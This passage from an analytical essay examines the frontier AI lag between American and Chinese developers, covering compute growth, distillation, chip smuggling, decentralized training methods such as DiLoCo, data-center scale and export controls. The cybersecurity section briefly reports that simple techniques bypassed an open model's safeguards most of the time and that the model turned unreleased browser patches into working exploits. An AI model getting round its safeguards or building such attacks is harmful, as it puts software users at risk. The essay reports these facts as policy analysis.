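The growth rate needs updating, so the table also uses Epoch AI's growth rates for compute spending at Anthropic (fourfold a year) and OpenAI (threefold). It keeps the MIT rates of progress for chips (1.4 times a year) and methods (2.8 times). The last row assumes that the leading developers' compute grows only as fast as worldwide additions of AI computing capacity, which Bogaart and colleagues put at about 2.5 times a year.

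| Basis for growth | Effective compute, growth per year | Lag with 3.5 times less compute | Lag with 7 times less | Lag with 10 times less |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIT comparison | 14 times | 5.7 months | 8.8 months | 10.5 months |
| Anthropic's spending | 15.7 times | 5.5 months | 8.5 months | 10.0 months |
| OpenAI's spending | 11.8 times | 6.1 months | 9.5 months | 11.2 months |
| World capacity additions | 7 times | 7.7 months | 12.0 months | 14.2 months |

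Whitfill and colleagues estimate that better methods add a factor of 3.5 a year. Using their estimate shortens the lag for a tenfold shortage by about a month in the first three rows, so the updates barely change the result as long as the leaders keep growing at their recent pace.

Most observed gaps are shorter than ten months. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, a developer three months behind has 1.9 times less of it than the leader, and one seven months behind has 4.7 times less. To stay within that range with a tenth of the leader's compute, a developer would have to make up a factor of two to five in some other way. The gaps of 8–10 months on private benchmarks correspond to a factor of about six to nine, which is close to the full tenfold shortage. If private benchmarks are the better guide, much of the apparent catching up happens only on tests that developers can prepare for.

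The size of Chinese developers' compute shortage is also uncertain. Epoch AI reports that in 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. Parrack's ratio between a leading American laboratory and a Chinese counterpart is only about 3.5 to 1. That ratio alone would produce a lag of five to six months, which would leave little of the observed lag unexplained.

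The discrepancy looks larger when individual models are compared. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP, about one-eleventh of what OpenAI used for GPT-5. Kimi K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored 148.2 on the ECI, close to GPT-5's 150. If better methods reduce the compute needed by a factor of 2.8 a year, they would save only a factor of 1.6 in that time, leaving a factor of seven unexplained. However, Epoch labels the GPT-5 figure speculative, and some large training runs have used compute inefficiently. For example, xAI's Grok 4 scored slightly below Kimi K2.5 despite using an estimated 86 times as much training compute.

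### Innovation and copying

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* discusses how developers with little compute could compete with those that have ten times more. A method narrows the gap only if it helps the smaller developer more than the larger one. If both gain equally from it, a tenfold gap remains tenfold.

A smaller developer could get ahead only by finding better methods. A small budget can encourage invention, as it did at DeepSeek, but large developers can run more experiments and probably attract more of the best researchers. OpenAI and Anthropic pay early-career researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek, after adjusting for the cost of living, and most Chinese AI researchers who move to American institutions stay there. Epoch therefore expects larger developers to innovate faster.

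Copying a method is easier than inventing it. Researchers change employers, talk to one another and reconstruct methods from published hints. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release despite limited public information. Several developers released reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1, some using much less training compute. Knowing that an approach works can help a lot, because a developer can then put its whole effort into that approach.

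Copying still takes time. Even a developer that understood a new method on the day of its release might need three months for its own training run, while the leader kept improving. Large developers also read the papers and study the weights that smaller ones publish. Epoch doubts that copying alone can make up for having a tenth of the compute. This seems right, since MiniMax and Z.ai still spend most of their research compute on experiments.

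### Distillation

Distillation probably helps smaller developers most. A stronger model writes worked solutions to many problems, and a weaker model learns to produce similar ones. This requires surprisingly little text. According to Epoch, about 4 billion tokens are enough to distill DeepSeek-R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens from Anthropic's Claude.

DeepSeek distilled R1 into several smaller Qwen2.5 models from Alibaba. The sizes in the table are the number of weights each model uses per token. AIME and MATH are sets of competition math problems, and GPQA tests science knowledge.

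| Model | Size | AIME | MATH | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 (the original) | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen, largest | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen, smallest | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model scores 86% as high as R1 on MATH but only 36% as high on AIME, so an evaluator who looked only at MATH would greatly overestimate how much it had learned. The amount of pre-training compute that distillation saves also depends on the benchmark. Epoch estimates that distillation reduced the compute needed for a given score several-fold on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH.

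Evidence from broader sets of tests is weaker. Olmo 3 beat the best other open models of its size with one-sixth of the training tokens, but distillation was only part of how it was trained. OpenAI's small models are probably several times smaller than the models they learned from, and people preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Epoch guesses that distillation narrows a tenfold compute gap severalfold without closing it. This agrees with the factor of two to five that the observed lags suggest, though both figures are rough.

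Distillation has limits besides model size. Distilled models may do well on popular tests but worse elsewhere, especially on tasks that require recalling facts. A developer that wants strong reasoning across many kinds of tasks still has to run large-scale reinforcement learning, which takes compute. Developers also can't distill a model that its owner keeps private.

Leading developers object to distillation. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) accuses Chinese laboratories of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect outputs from American models. Anthropic sells access to such models, so it has a commercial interest in stopping this. Anthropic also argues that export controls would make distillation less effective, since a laboratory needs a minimum amount of compute to do it well.

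### Rented and smuggled chips

Some Chinese developers reduce their shortage of compute by using smuggled chips or renting chips abroad. Smuggled chips may make up roughly a third of China's compute. Anthropic cites a *Financial Times* report that Alibaba and ByteDance train their flagship models in Southeast Asian data centers, on chips that the United States bans companies from selling to China. American law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them. In January 2026, the House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 for a bill to cover remote access, but the Senate had not passed it by May.

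Smuggling can also happen on a large scale. American prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. Part of Chinese developers' apparent efficiency may therefore come from compute that outsiders don't count.

### Will the gap widen?

The strongest reason to expect the capability gap to widen is that the compute gap may be growing. Anthropic cites an analysis projecting that Huawei would produce 4% as much total computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. Tang Jie, the chief executive of Z.ai, has said that the gap between Chinese and American AI may be widening. Leading developers can also use their own best models for research, which could widen the capability gap even if the compute gap stayed constant. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) adds that closed laboratories may pull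 ahead by training directly on feedback from their users.

A growing compute gap would lengthen the lead only slowly, however. If the leader's compute spending grows fourfold a year and its rival's grows threefold, the ratio between them rises by a third each year. By the formula above, that adds about 1.3 months to the lead per year.

Anthropic's most ambitious claim looks doubtful. The company says the United States and its allies might lock in a lead of 12–24 months if they stop smuggling, offshore access and distillation. It also cites an estimate that tighter controls would give America about 11 times as much compute as China's AI sector. If effective compute grows 14-fold a year, an 11-fold advantage is worth about 11 months, so a 12-month lead is plausible if nearly all catching up stops. A 24-month lead would require an almost 200-fold advantage, so compute alone would not provide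 it, though AI-run research might make up the difference.

The argument against a widening gap relies on the record so far. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, divide recent history into three eras and measure how long open-weight models took to match the first closed model of each. That time roughly halved from each era to the next, falling to 8.5 months in the reasoning era, which began with o1, and then to 4.8 months in the current era of agents, which the article dates from Claude Opus 4.5.

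That trend is less dramatic than it sounds, because the leaders have released better models by the time open-weight models match the first model of an era. The result also depends on which model counts as the first. Open-weight models took six months, not 4.8, to match GPT-5.2, which scored higher than Opus 4.5 on the same tests. Cloutier and colleagues still prefer Claude Fable 5 for their daily work, although Kimi K3 may score higher on their benchmarks.

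Mozilla's figures have a similar weakness. They show time horizons doubling every 3.9 months for open-weight models and every 5.5 months for closed ones. If both rates continued, open-weight models would overtake closed ones in about eleven months. That is unlikely, because a developer that learns by copying will probably slow down as it approaches the leader and has less left to copy. Interconnects expects open models to remain in "perpetual catch-up" because closed ones keep mastering new tasks.

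Epoch AI thinks the gap between the United States and China is unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years. After that, it depends on how quickly China can make its own advanced chips and how much its government wants to spend on them. The measurements so far fit a roughly steady lag better than a sharply growing or shrinking one. The lag's apparent rise from three months to four on the ECI is smaller than the difference between Epoch's two ways of counting it.

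### Unreleased models and the use of a short lead

All these figures compare public models, but developers often have stronger unreleased ones. Cloutier and colleagues note that OpenAI released GPT-4 after finishing its training 218 days earlier. They estimate that the gap was about 114 days between the end of training for Anthropic's Mythos and the release of Fable.

What matters for the private lead is the difference between the two developers' delays:

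private lead = public lead + leader's delay − follower's delay

Suppose the leader holds its models back for 114 days and the follower for 30 (a made-up figure). A public lead of 64 days, like the one over Kimi K3.1 Pro at its release, would then mean a private lead of 148 days. If the follower waits just as long as the leader, the private lead equals the public one. Outsiders rarely know either delay, so a government that relies on public scores could overestimate or underestimate the lead.

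Cybersecurity is the clearest example of what a developer can do with such a lead. Anthropic first gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) reports that these partners found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. The developers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. Within about five months, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, an open-weight model that can also build complete attacks on its own. In Anthropic's simulated tests, simple techniques bypassed GLM-5.3's safeguards 64–100% of the time.

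Finding flaws early protects people only if they receive the fixes in time. Epoch AI gave security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users to GLM-5.3, which turned them into working attacks on six releases of the browser for about $1,000 each. A five-month lead is plenty for a browser that updates itself, but it may be too short for routers and industrial equipment that owners seldom update.

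The leader can also use those months to attack. A government with sole access to a model like Mythos Preview could break into foreign networks before anyone repaired them. Anthropic warns that China could have done this if a Chinese lab had built such a model first.

Keeping a model private protects the developer's lead because rivals can't distill the model, but the developer gives up sales that could pay for the next training run. It can still use the model for its own research. The more such research speeds up progress, the more a few months of private access are worth.

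## Whether frontier training has to happen at a few large sites

Developers can now train one model on chips in several states, and perhaps several countries, if the sites exchange data quickly enough or rarely enough. For most of the history of large models, the chips had to be close together, and a proposal to train frontier models in a few facilities assumes that they still do.

### Why slow links leave chips idle

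A frontier model is too large for one chip, so developers divide the work in several ways at once. In tensor parallelism, a group of chips shares each multiplication. In pipeline parallelism, different chips handle different layers of the network. With both methods, the chips constantly pass intermediate results to each other, so they need very fast connections. In data parallelism, each group of chips holds a full copy of the model and processes its own share of a batch of text. The groups then exchange gradients (the changes to the weights that each group calculates from its text), average them, and update every copy in the same way.

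Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* describes chips updating one another several times a second in conventional training. No group of chips can start the next step until this exchange is over, so one slow connection delays the whole run.

Data parallelism needs the least communication, so developers use it between sites. For a model with a trillion parameters (weights), stored at two bytes each, one full exchange sends 2 terabytes, or 16 terabits, which takes 16 seconds over a link of 1 terabit per second. If the chips compute for five seconds per step and then wait for the exchange, they are idle 76% of the time. The table shows how a faster link, compression and less frequent exchange would change this.

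| Link (terabits per second) | Bits per value | Steps between exchanges | Exchange time per step | Time idle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 1 | 16 seconds | 76% |
| 10 | 16 | 1 | 1.6 seconds | 24% |
| 400 | 16 | 1 | 0.04 seconds | 1% |
| 1 | 4 | 1 | 4 seconds | 44% |
| 1 | 16 | 100 | 0.16 seconds | 3% |
| 1 | 4 | 100 | 0.04 seconds | 1% |
| 0.01 | 4 | 100 | 4 seconds | 44% |

Chips that can keep computing while they exchange data sit idle only if the exchange takes longer than the computation. Distance itself adds little delay, because light travels through 1,000 km of fiber in about 5 milliseconds.

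Compressing the values sent between sites may do little harm to training, though the evidence comes from small models. *A Link Budget for Learning* (Reddy, 2026) simulated training over 1,000 km of fiber. At 16 bits per value, one wavelength of light carried 52 billion values a second, so a trillion values would take about 19 seconds. At 5 bits, it carried 158 billion a second, which would cut the time to about 6 seconds. A fiber can carry dozens of wavelengths at once. Sending 5 bits per value raised the final error of a 22,000-parameter network by only about 0.4%, and a language model with 70 million parameters tolerated even 1 bit per value early in training. However, the numbers that set the scale for each block of values had to arrive intact. An error in one of every million of those bits ended the run.

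### A 10-gigawatt run over dedicated fiber

Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* describes a much larger hypothetical run across 23 data centers beside existing gas power plants in the eastern United States, joined by 4,800 km of fiber. Together, the data centers would use 10 gigawatts (GW) and train a 72-trillion-parameter model with 5 × 10^28 FLOP, about 100 times the compute used for Grok 4.

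Training the model on 2,000 trillion tokens in batches of 1.1 billion takes about 1.8 million steps. To finish in 100 days, the sites have to complete a step every 4.8 seconds. With links of 6,000 terabits per second between neighboring sites, each exchange takes about 0.22 seconds, which adds less than 5% to the training time even if the chips sit idle during the exchange. The network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

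The result depends heavily on the batch size, which Epoch AI extrapolates from smaller models. DeepSeek used batches of at most 63 million tokens for its V3 model. With batches that small, the sites would compute each step in under 0.3 seconds, and exchanging data would take almost as long.

The example also assumes that each site can coordinate its own chips. According to Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training*, runs above about 2 × 10^28 FLOP in three months would be inefficient with the technology of the time, because moving data within and between chips would take longer than the computing. Building everything on a single campus wouldn't avoid this limit.

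### Exchanging updates less often

Dedicated fiber lets distant sites follow the same procedure as a single site. The alternative is to change the procedure so that ordinary links are enough. Google DeepMind's DiLoCo (short for "distributed low-communication"), published in 2023, is the best-known method. It works in rounds:

1. Every site starts with the same weights and its own share of the training data.
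2. Each site trains alone for H steps, often 100 or more.
3. Each site subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with and sends the difference.
4. A second optimizer averages the differences and uses the average to update the shared model. It also carries over part of the previous rounds' direction, which works much better than simply averaging the weights.
5. Every site receives the updated weights and begins the next round.

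The sites communicate once every H steps, so they send H times less data. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) reports that DiLoCo lost only a little performance with up to 500 steps between exchanges.

But the copies drift apart between exchanges, and averaging them is less effective when there are more of them. Epoch AI cites results in which going from one site to eight had the same effect as losing a third of the training compute. If the penalty grows by the same factor with each doubling, four sites need about 1.3 times the compute of one site to get the same result, and 10,000 sites need six times as much. The evidence on this penalty is mixed. *Can Model Merging Improve Aggregation in DiLoCo?* (2026) describes poorer averaging as a drawback of communicating less, but also notes that DiLoCo can match or beat standard training with the same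 compute.

Streaming DiLoCo (2025) divides the model into fragments and sends them at different times, so the links never carry the whole model at once. Sites keep training while the data travels. With values compressed to 4 bits, the method needs about a hundredth of the bandwidth of ordinary data parallelism.

Both versions still make fast sites wait for slow ones. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush, Donchev and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. A central program collects fragments from whichever sites are ready, after a short grace period for late ones, and gives more weight to sites that have processed more text. A site that breaks down can rejoin later. In a simulation of 1.2 million chips, each failing once a year on average, a chip failed about every 26 seconds. With the chips divided into eight groups, the system spent 88% of its time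 on useful work. Standard training spent 58% of its time on useful work when it could continue on the remaining chips after a failure, and 27% when it couldn't.

Douillard (2026) reports in *Decoupled DiLoCo* that Google trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four American regions, over links of only 2–5 gigabits per second, more than 20 times faster than with conventional synchronization. In other experiments, models trained with the new method averaged 64.1% on benchmarks, against 64.4% for standard training. A trillion-parameter model would be about 80 times larger than the one in the four-region test, so the method is still unproven at frontier scale.

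### Companies with several campuses, and volunteers

A company that links its own campuses and a group of volunteers who train over the internet can use the same algorithms but have very different amounts of compute. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025) uses "distributed" for training that one organization coordinates across distant sites and "decentralised" for training on contributed chips without a central coordinator.

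Companies have already trained frontier models across several data centers. *Multicluster training* cites Google's statement that it trained Gemini across multiple sites and OpenAI's confirmation that it used several clusters for GPT-4.5. Epoch's estimates, reproduced in *Power & grid demand*, put the training compute for GPT-4.5 at about 4 × 10^26 FLOP, close to the 5 × 10^26 for Grok 4, the largest run listed. But nobody outside the companies knows how far apart the data centers were.

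Microsoft has since built a much longer link, connecting its Fairwater sites in Wisconsin and Atlanta, which are about 700 miles apart according to GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* The company's *From Wisconsin to Atlanta* describes the sites as part of a network that works on one training job. Nvidia tested training a 340-billion-parameter model across two data centers 1,000 km apart. In June 2026, seven months after Microsoft's announcement, Epoch AI still described training clusters that span several campuses as uncommon and demonstrated only below frontier scale.

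Volunteers are much further behind. With a typical home upload speed of 60 megabits per second, ordinary data parallelism would take about 5,000 years to train DeepSeek V3. Low-communication methods make volunteer training possible, but at a modest scale. For INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, contributors alternated between training alone for about 38 minutes and exchanging updates for seven. At the end of 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the largest decentralized pre-training runs had used 6 × 10^22 to 6 × 10^23 FLOP, about a thousandth of the compute in the largest frontier runs.

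The compute used in decentralized runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with fivefold a year for frontier training. If both trends continued, decentralized training would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts it will, because organizers would have to find enough chips. Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, had enough computing power at its peak for a run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, roughly the scale of GPT-4. A network worth as much as Bitcoin's mining equipment could reach 3 × 10^27 FLOP, but Bitcoin, unlike a volunteer project, pays its contributors.

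Better communication also doesn't reduce the total compute a model needs. Kryś and colleagues point out that large companies can adopt any method volunteers invent and apply it to far more chips.

### Work that spreads more easily than pre-training

Pre-training is the hardest kind of training to spread across sites because every copy of the model has to be updated with what the others learn. In reinforcement learning, most chips generate independent attempts at tasks, and distant sites need to send back only text and scores. An attempt of 10,000 tokens is roughly 40 kilobytes of plain text, so a million attempts come to about 40 gigabytes, a fiftieth of the size of one copy of the trillion-parameter model.

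The sites that generate attempts need new weights from time to time, but the weights can arrive late. Developers often let the copies run two to five updates behind. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2 this way, with more than 800 contributing machines and about four times as much compute for generating attempts as for updating the model. Later tests suggested that INTELLECT-2 performed worse than the model it started from, though Kryś and colleagues say it is unclear whether decentralized training was the cause.

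Experiments are also easy to spread out, because each small training run can use a different site. Inference is even easier, because copies that serve different users don't need to exchange anything.

These activities use most of a developer's compute. If OpenAI still divides its compute as it did recently, final runs take about 5% of the total (a tenth of the half that goes to research), and some of that is reinforcement learning. Microsoft's *Infinite scale* (2025) also describes training as a range of workloads with different requirements instead of one huge job.

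A final run, however, needs all its chips at the same time. If a developer uses 5% of a year's compute on one three-month run, it needs a fifth of its chips for those three months. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, that would have been about 340,000 H100-equivalents, few enough to fit in the largest data centers of the time. OpenAI therefore did not need to put all its chips in one place, but it could use one very large site for a final run.

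### The growth of single sites

Epoch AI finds that the computing capacity of the largest data center has doubled every seven months since August 2024, or grown about 3.3-fold a year. Allowing for errors in the estimates, the annual growth could be between 2.3-fold and 5.1-fold.

| Date | Record holder | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| September 2024 | Colossus 1 (SpaceXAI) | 100,000 |
| June 2025 | New Carlisle (Amazon, for Anthropic) | 300,000 |
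| March 2026 | New Carlisle | 690,000 |
| July 2026 (projected) | Colossus 2 (SpaceXAI) | 1.1 million |
| November 2027 (projected) | QTS Cedar Rapids | 3.5 million |
| January 2028 (projected) | Hyperion (Meta) | 3.7 million |

At the 30% efficiency that Epoch assumes for training, 1.1 million H100-equivalents could perform about 5.6 × 10^27 FLOP in 100 days, or 11 times the compute used to train Grok 4. Hyperion could reach about 1.9 × 10^28 FLOP, close to the point where data movement becomes a serious problem. Both figures assume that the owner devotes the whole site to one run.

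Power grows more slowly than computing capacity because newer chips do more work per watt. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for power at a single site doubles every ten months. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* lists New Carlisle as the largest site in November 2026, at about 1,037 megawatts (MW). The largest site under construction, Microsoft's Fairwater Wisconsin, should reach about 2,263 MW in 2028. If the record kept doubling every ten months, it would pass 10,000 MW in 2029.

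Few places can supply that much power. The gas plant with the most spare capacity in Epoch AI's search had about 800 MW. Even the highest-capacity American transmission corridors carry only 6–7 GW over long distances. Applications to connect more than 200 MW to the grid take over 55 months to process, and utilities hesitate to build for a single huge customer that might go bankrupt. More power is available if the demand is spread across many locations. Epoch cites an estimate that the American grid could supply 76 GW to new data centers if those data centers cut their use for 22 hours a year.

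Companies still prefer one campus when they can get the power. Crusoe has said its Wyoming site could grow to 10 GW. Using several sites requires more permits and more complicated software, and it adds connections that can fail. A future training method might also need more communication than long-distance links can provide. Epoch AI therefore expects developers to build the largest sites they can and to divide runs between them mainly at scales above 10 GW.

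### Why developers can't just train for longer

A developer could run the same chips for longer instead of adding more. Frontier training runs have become about 1.4 times as long each year since 2020. But a longer run has to start earlier, with older chips and methods, and past some length, starting later would produce a better model by the same release date.

A simple calculation shows where that point is. Suppose chips and methods together improve at a continuous rate r, and a run keeps whatever it started with. For a fixed release date and number of chips, a run that lasts d years delivers effective compute proportional to

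d × e^(−rd)

A longer run raises the first factor but lowers the second, because it has to start earlier. The product is largest when d = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold, so r = ln(3 × 1.35), or about 1.4. The best run length is therefore about 0.72 years, or 8.6 months. Uncertainty about the rates gives a range of 6.1 to 14.2 months.

The limit is soft. By the same formula, a 12-month run delivers only 6% less than the best possible run. A three-month run delivers two-thirds as much as the best run with about a third of the chip time, which leaves the chips free for other work, so a developer has good reasons to stop well before nine months. Developers can also weaken the limit by adding new chips partway through a run.

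Faster research would shorten the best length for a training run. If methods improved ninefold a year instead of threefold, which is twice the rate on a logarithmic scale, the best length would fall to about 4.8 months. The developer would need about 1.8 times as many chips to do the same amount of computing in that time. So if AI systems speed up AI research, they will give developers more reason to use several sites at once.

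Epoch AI expects run lengths to reach the limit around 2027. Until now, single sites have grown 3.3-fold a year and runs have lengthened 1.4-fold a year, together about 4.6-fold, which is close to the historical fivefold growth in training compute. If runs stopped lengthening but compute kept growing fivefold, one site would soon be too small. If a frontier run filled the largest site at first, a frontier run a year later would need about 1.5 of the largest sites of its time, and one after three years would need 3.5. Developers could instead accept slower growth in training compute.

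### Few sites, few owners or few countries

Large sites are more efficient for frontier training, but communication limits no longer require developers to use only one. With dedicated fiber, developers could probably train a frontier model across a few dozen sites at little extra cost. Using thousands of small sites would be much less efficient, because training methods that need little communication produce worse models as the number of model copies grows.

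The cost of chips is the main pressure toward having few owners. In principle, several companies or governments could contribute data centers to one run, and Google's experiments with two generations of its own chips suggest that the hardware needn't be identical. But each site in an ordinary data-parallel run holds a full copy of the weights, so every participant would have to trust the others with the finished model, and each additional site would be another place where it could be stolen.

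Training also does not technically have to stay in one country. The MAREA cable under the Atlantic has a capacity of about 200 terabits per second. If a developer could use all of it, the trillion-parameter exchange would take 0.08 seconds, plus about 0.03 seconds for a 6,000 km crossing. Epoch's 72-trillion-parameter model would need almost six seconds per exchange, too long for a five-second step, but a hundredfold reduction in communication would cut the exchange to less than 0.1 seconds. American and European sites could therefore train one model together if their governments allowed it.

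The same methods would help a rival whose data centers are small. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei's site in Horinger, in northern China, has 7% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, so China would need to link about 14 such sites to match it. China would still need the chips to fill them, so limits on chip sales can hold back a rival even if limits on data center size can't.

The benefits of pooling compute are therefore a reason to coordinate many chips on one training run, but only a weak reason to put them all on a few campuses.

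## The case for keeping frontier training among allies

Pooling compute makes training more productive, but the case for pooling it in allied countries is a separate, strategic one. Its supporters argue that a lead in frontier AI brings military and political advantage, and that the allies can hold the lead because they control the supply of chips. They also argue that a longer lead leaves more time for safety work, and that a few large clusters in trusted countries are easier to oversee.

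Anthropic has published one of the fullest defenses of this position. It competes with the Chinese laboratories it wants governments to restrict, so its figures are worth tracing to their sources.

### What a lead would be worth

Authoritarian governments need people to carry out surveillance and repression, which limits how much they can do. Anthropic argues that powerful AI could remove this limit. It also expects that a government could deploy a new military capability, such as finding software flaws or coordinating drones, within weeks. China's armed forces already buy commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. Anthropic also expects better models to speed up research on chips, biotechnology and materials, so a lead in AI would spread to other technologies.

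The claim about weeks is most convincing for hacking, because a government can use a hacking model on the day it is ready. A drone swarm also needs drones, trained crews and tests, which usually take armed forces years. America's lead over China averaged seven months from 2023 to 2025. A lead of that length could decide a contest over software flaws but barely affect one over weapons.

A country also has to use its models to gain anything from them. Anthropic accepts that China could make up for weaker models by adopting AI faster at home and selling it cheaply abroad. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, McGuire judges that China equals or surpasses the United States in data, research talent, algorithms, applications and electricity, and trails only in chips.

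That exception matters because widespread use of AI takes chips too. In December 2025, McGuire found no evidence that any Chinese company owned and ran a large AI cluster outside China. American cloud companies were spending seven times as much on AI data centers as their Chinese competitors. In a text published by the Hudson Institute, David Feith calls compute the likely decisive factor because frontier AI increasingly benefits from scale. If he is right, much of the advantage comes from having far more chips, and only part from having a slightly better model.

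### Who controls the supply of chips

The supply chain for leading AI chips runs through several allied countries. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design the chips, and TSMC fabricates them in Taiwan with machines from the Netherlands, Japan and the United States. The chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory that sit beside the processor and supply it with data quickly. Samsung and SK Hynix in South Korea and Micron in the United States make HBM.

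Export controls apply at several of these points. In October 2022, the United States barred sales to China of chips at least as powerful as Nvidia's A100, a 2020 model. The United States and its allies also restrict sales of chipmaking machines, and since December 2024 the United States has controlled high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Epoch AI finds that SMIC, China's leading chip fabricator, fits about 113 million transistors into a square millimeter. That is half the density of the TSMC process used to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips.

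The strongest reason for an alliance is that a Dutch or South Korean company that sold freely to China would undo much of what American controls achieve. That is a reason to cooperate on sales, but not to share the training, because Dutch limits on exports of chipmaking machines would work just as well if every frontier run took place in Texas. The United States could offer its allies a share of the data centers in return for their help.

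### Where the 4% and 2% figures come from

Anthropic and McGuire both put the total computing power of Huawei, China's leading AI chip designer, at 4% of Nvidia's in 2026 and 2% in 2027. McGuire's figures come from comparing the two companies' roadmaps, and Anthropic attributes its own to an analysis of the same roadmaps.

McGuire estimates total computing power by multiplying the performance of each chip by the number produced, and gives two scenarios for Huawei. The 4% and 2% figures come from the high scenario, in which Huawei makes 2 million chips in 2026 and 4 million in 2027, twice as many as in the median scenario. In the high scenario, Huawei makes about 30% as many chips as Nvidia in 2026, and most of the gap in total computing power comes from Huawei's chips being weaker. McGuire expects Nvidia's best chip to be 17 times as powerful as Huawei's by late 2027.

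Epoch AI later made its own estimate from the supply of memory, which currently limits Huawei's production more than anything else.

| Estimate | Huawei chips in 2026 | Share of Nvidia's output in 2026 | Later share |
|---|---|---|---|
| McGuire, high scenario | 2 million | 4% | 2% in 2027 |
| McGuire, median scenario | 1 million | Under 3% | 1% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all sources of memory | 1.5 million | Under 4% | Not given |
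| Epoch AI, Chinese-made HBM only | 240,000 | About 0.5% | About 1% in 2028 |

Anthropic therefore chose the scenario less favorable to its argument, and Epoch AI's estimate for 2026 supports it. At the extremes of Epoch AI's uncertainty, Huawei's share in 2026 reaches only 6%. The 2% for 2027 is less certain, because about a third of Huawei's 2026 chips depend on stockpiled or smuggled foreign HBM, and the stockpile is running out.

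The percentages compare only Huawei and Nvidia, so they leave out chips from Google and Amazon and from other Chinese designers such as Cambricon and Alibaba. They cover one year's production, so they also exclude the chips that China has already imported, smuggled or rented, which help explain why it holds about 10% of the world's AI compute. The gap is smaller for some kinds of inference, where memory speed matters more than calculation speed. Measured by memory bandwidth, Huawei's output from Chinese-made HBM would rise from 1.4% of Nvidia's in 2026 to 3.2% in 2028.

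### Do controls only delay China?

Critics of export controls argue that the controls protect Chinese chipmakers from their strongest competitor. ITIF (2025), a technology policy think tank, made this case after Washington restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier rules. Nvidia reported a loss of $5.5 billion. ITIF argues that the American market is too small to pay for each new generation of chips, so lost sales in China weaken American companies and give Chinese ones a reason to replace them. CSIS's *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge* describes a whole-of-nation Chinese effort to become independent of Western chip technology.

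Some of this is already happening. Chinese companies stockpiled more than 10 million stacks of foreign HBM before the December 2024 controls took effect. Epoch AI cites an estimate that CXMT, China's largest memory maker, will increase its HBM capacity from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 100,000 in 2028. Tom's Hardware cited a forecast that Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market could fall from 66% in 2024 to about 8%, and later reported that it had reached zero.

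Huawei's new customers may matter as much as the extra factories. Nvidia's software is good partly because frontier developers push its chips to their limits and report what fails. Epoch AI thinks export controls could give Huawei the same benefit by moving Chinese developers onto its chips, though it thinks this process is at an early stage. DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's chips but could not complete a run, even with help from engineers Huawei sent, and went back to Nvidia.

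Anthropic replies that China began its major chip programs, including Made in China 2025, years before the controls. That shows the controls didn't create China's ambition, though they could still have made it more urgent. The better reply is that China's chip production may remain far behind despite the effort. In an optimistic scenario for Chinese memory production, Epoch AI estimates that Huawei could make the equivalent of 12–18 million H100s in 2030. Nvidia should make the equivalent of nearly 100 million in 2028.

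The argument about lost revenue is weaker while chips are scarce. McGuire notes that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand, so chips it can't sell to China can go to other buyers. If demand for AI chips fell, losing sales to China would hurt Nvidia more.

A rough estimate suggests that one year of unrestricted chip sales to China would shorten the US lead by months rather than years. In December 2025, the Trump administration announced plans to approve sales of Nvidia's H200 to China. McGuire considers a case in which Nvidia sells three million of them there in 2026. An H200 calculates about as fast as an H100. China had roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, and Huawei's 2026 production would bring that to about 2.9 million, leaving aside new smuggling and other chipmakers. The H200s would roughly double that total to 5.9 million. If the frontier's effective compute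 grows 14-fold a year, a doubling equals about three months of growth.

CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* concludes that controls can at best slow Chinese efforts, but that they still help American strategy. Whether a delay is enough depends on when AI becomes powerful enough to change the balance of power. Anthropic expects AI to reach that point by 2028, before China can make competitive chips in large numbers. If Ege Erdil's median date of 2040 for full automation is closer to the truth, China will have had more than a decade to build the chip industry that the controls encouraged.

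### Does a lead give time for safety?

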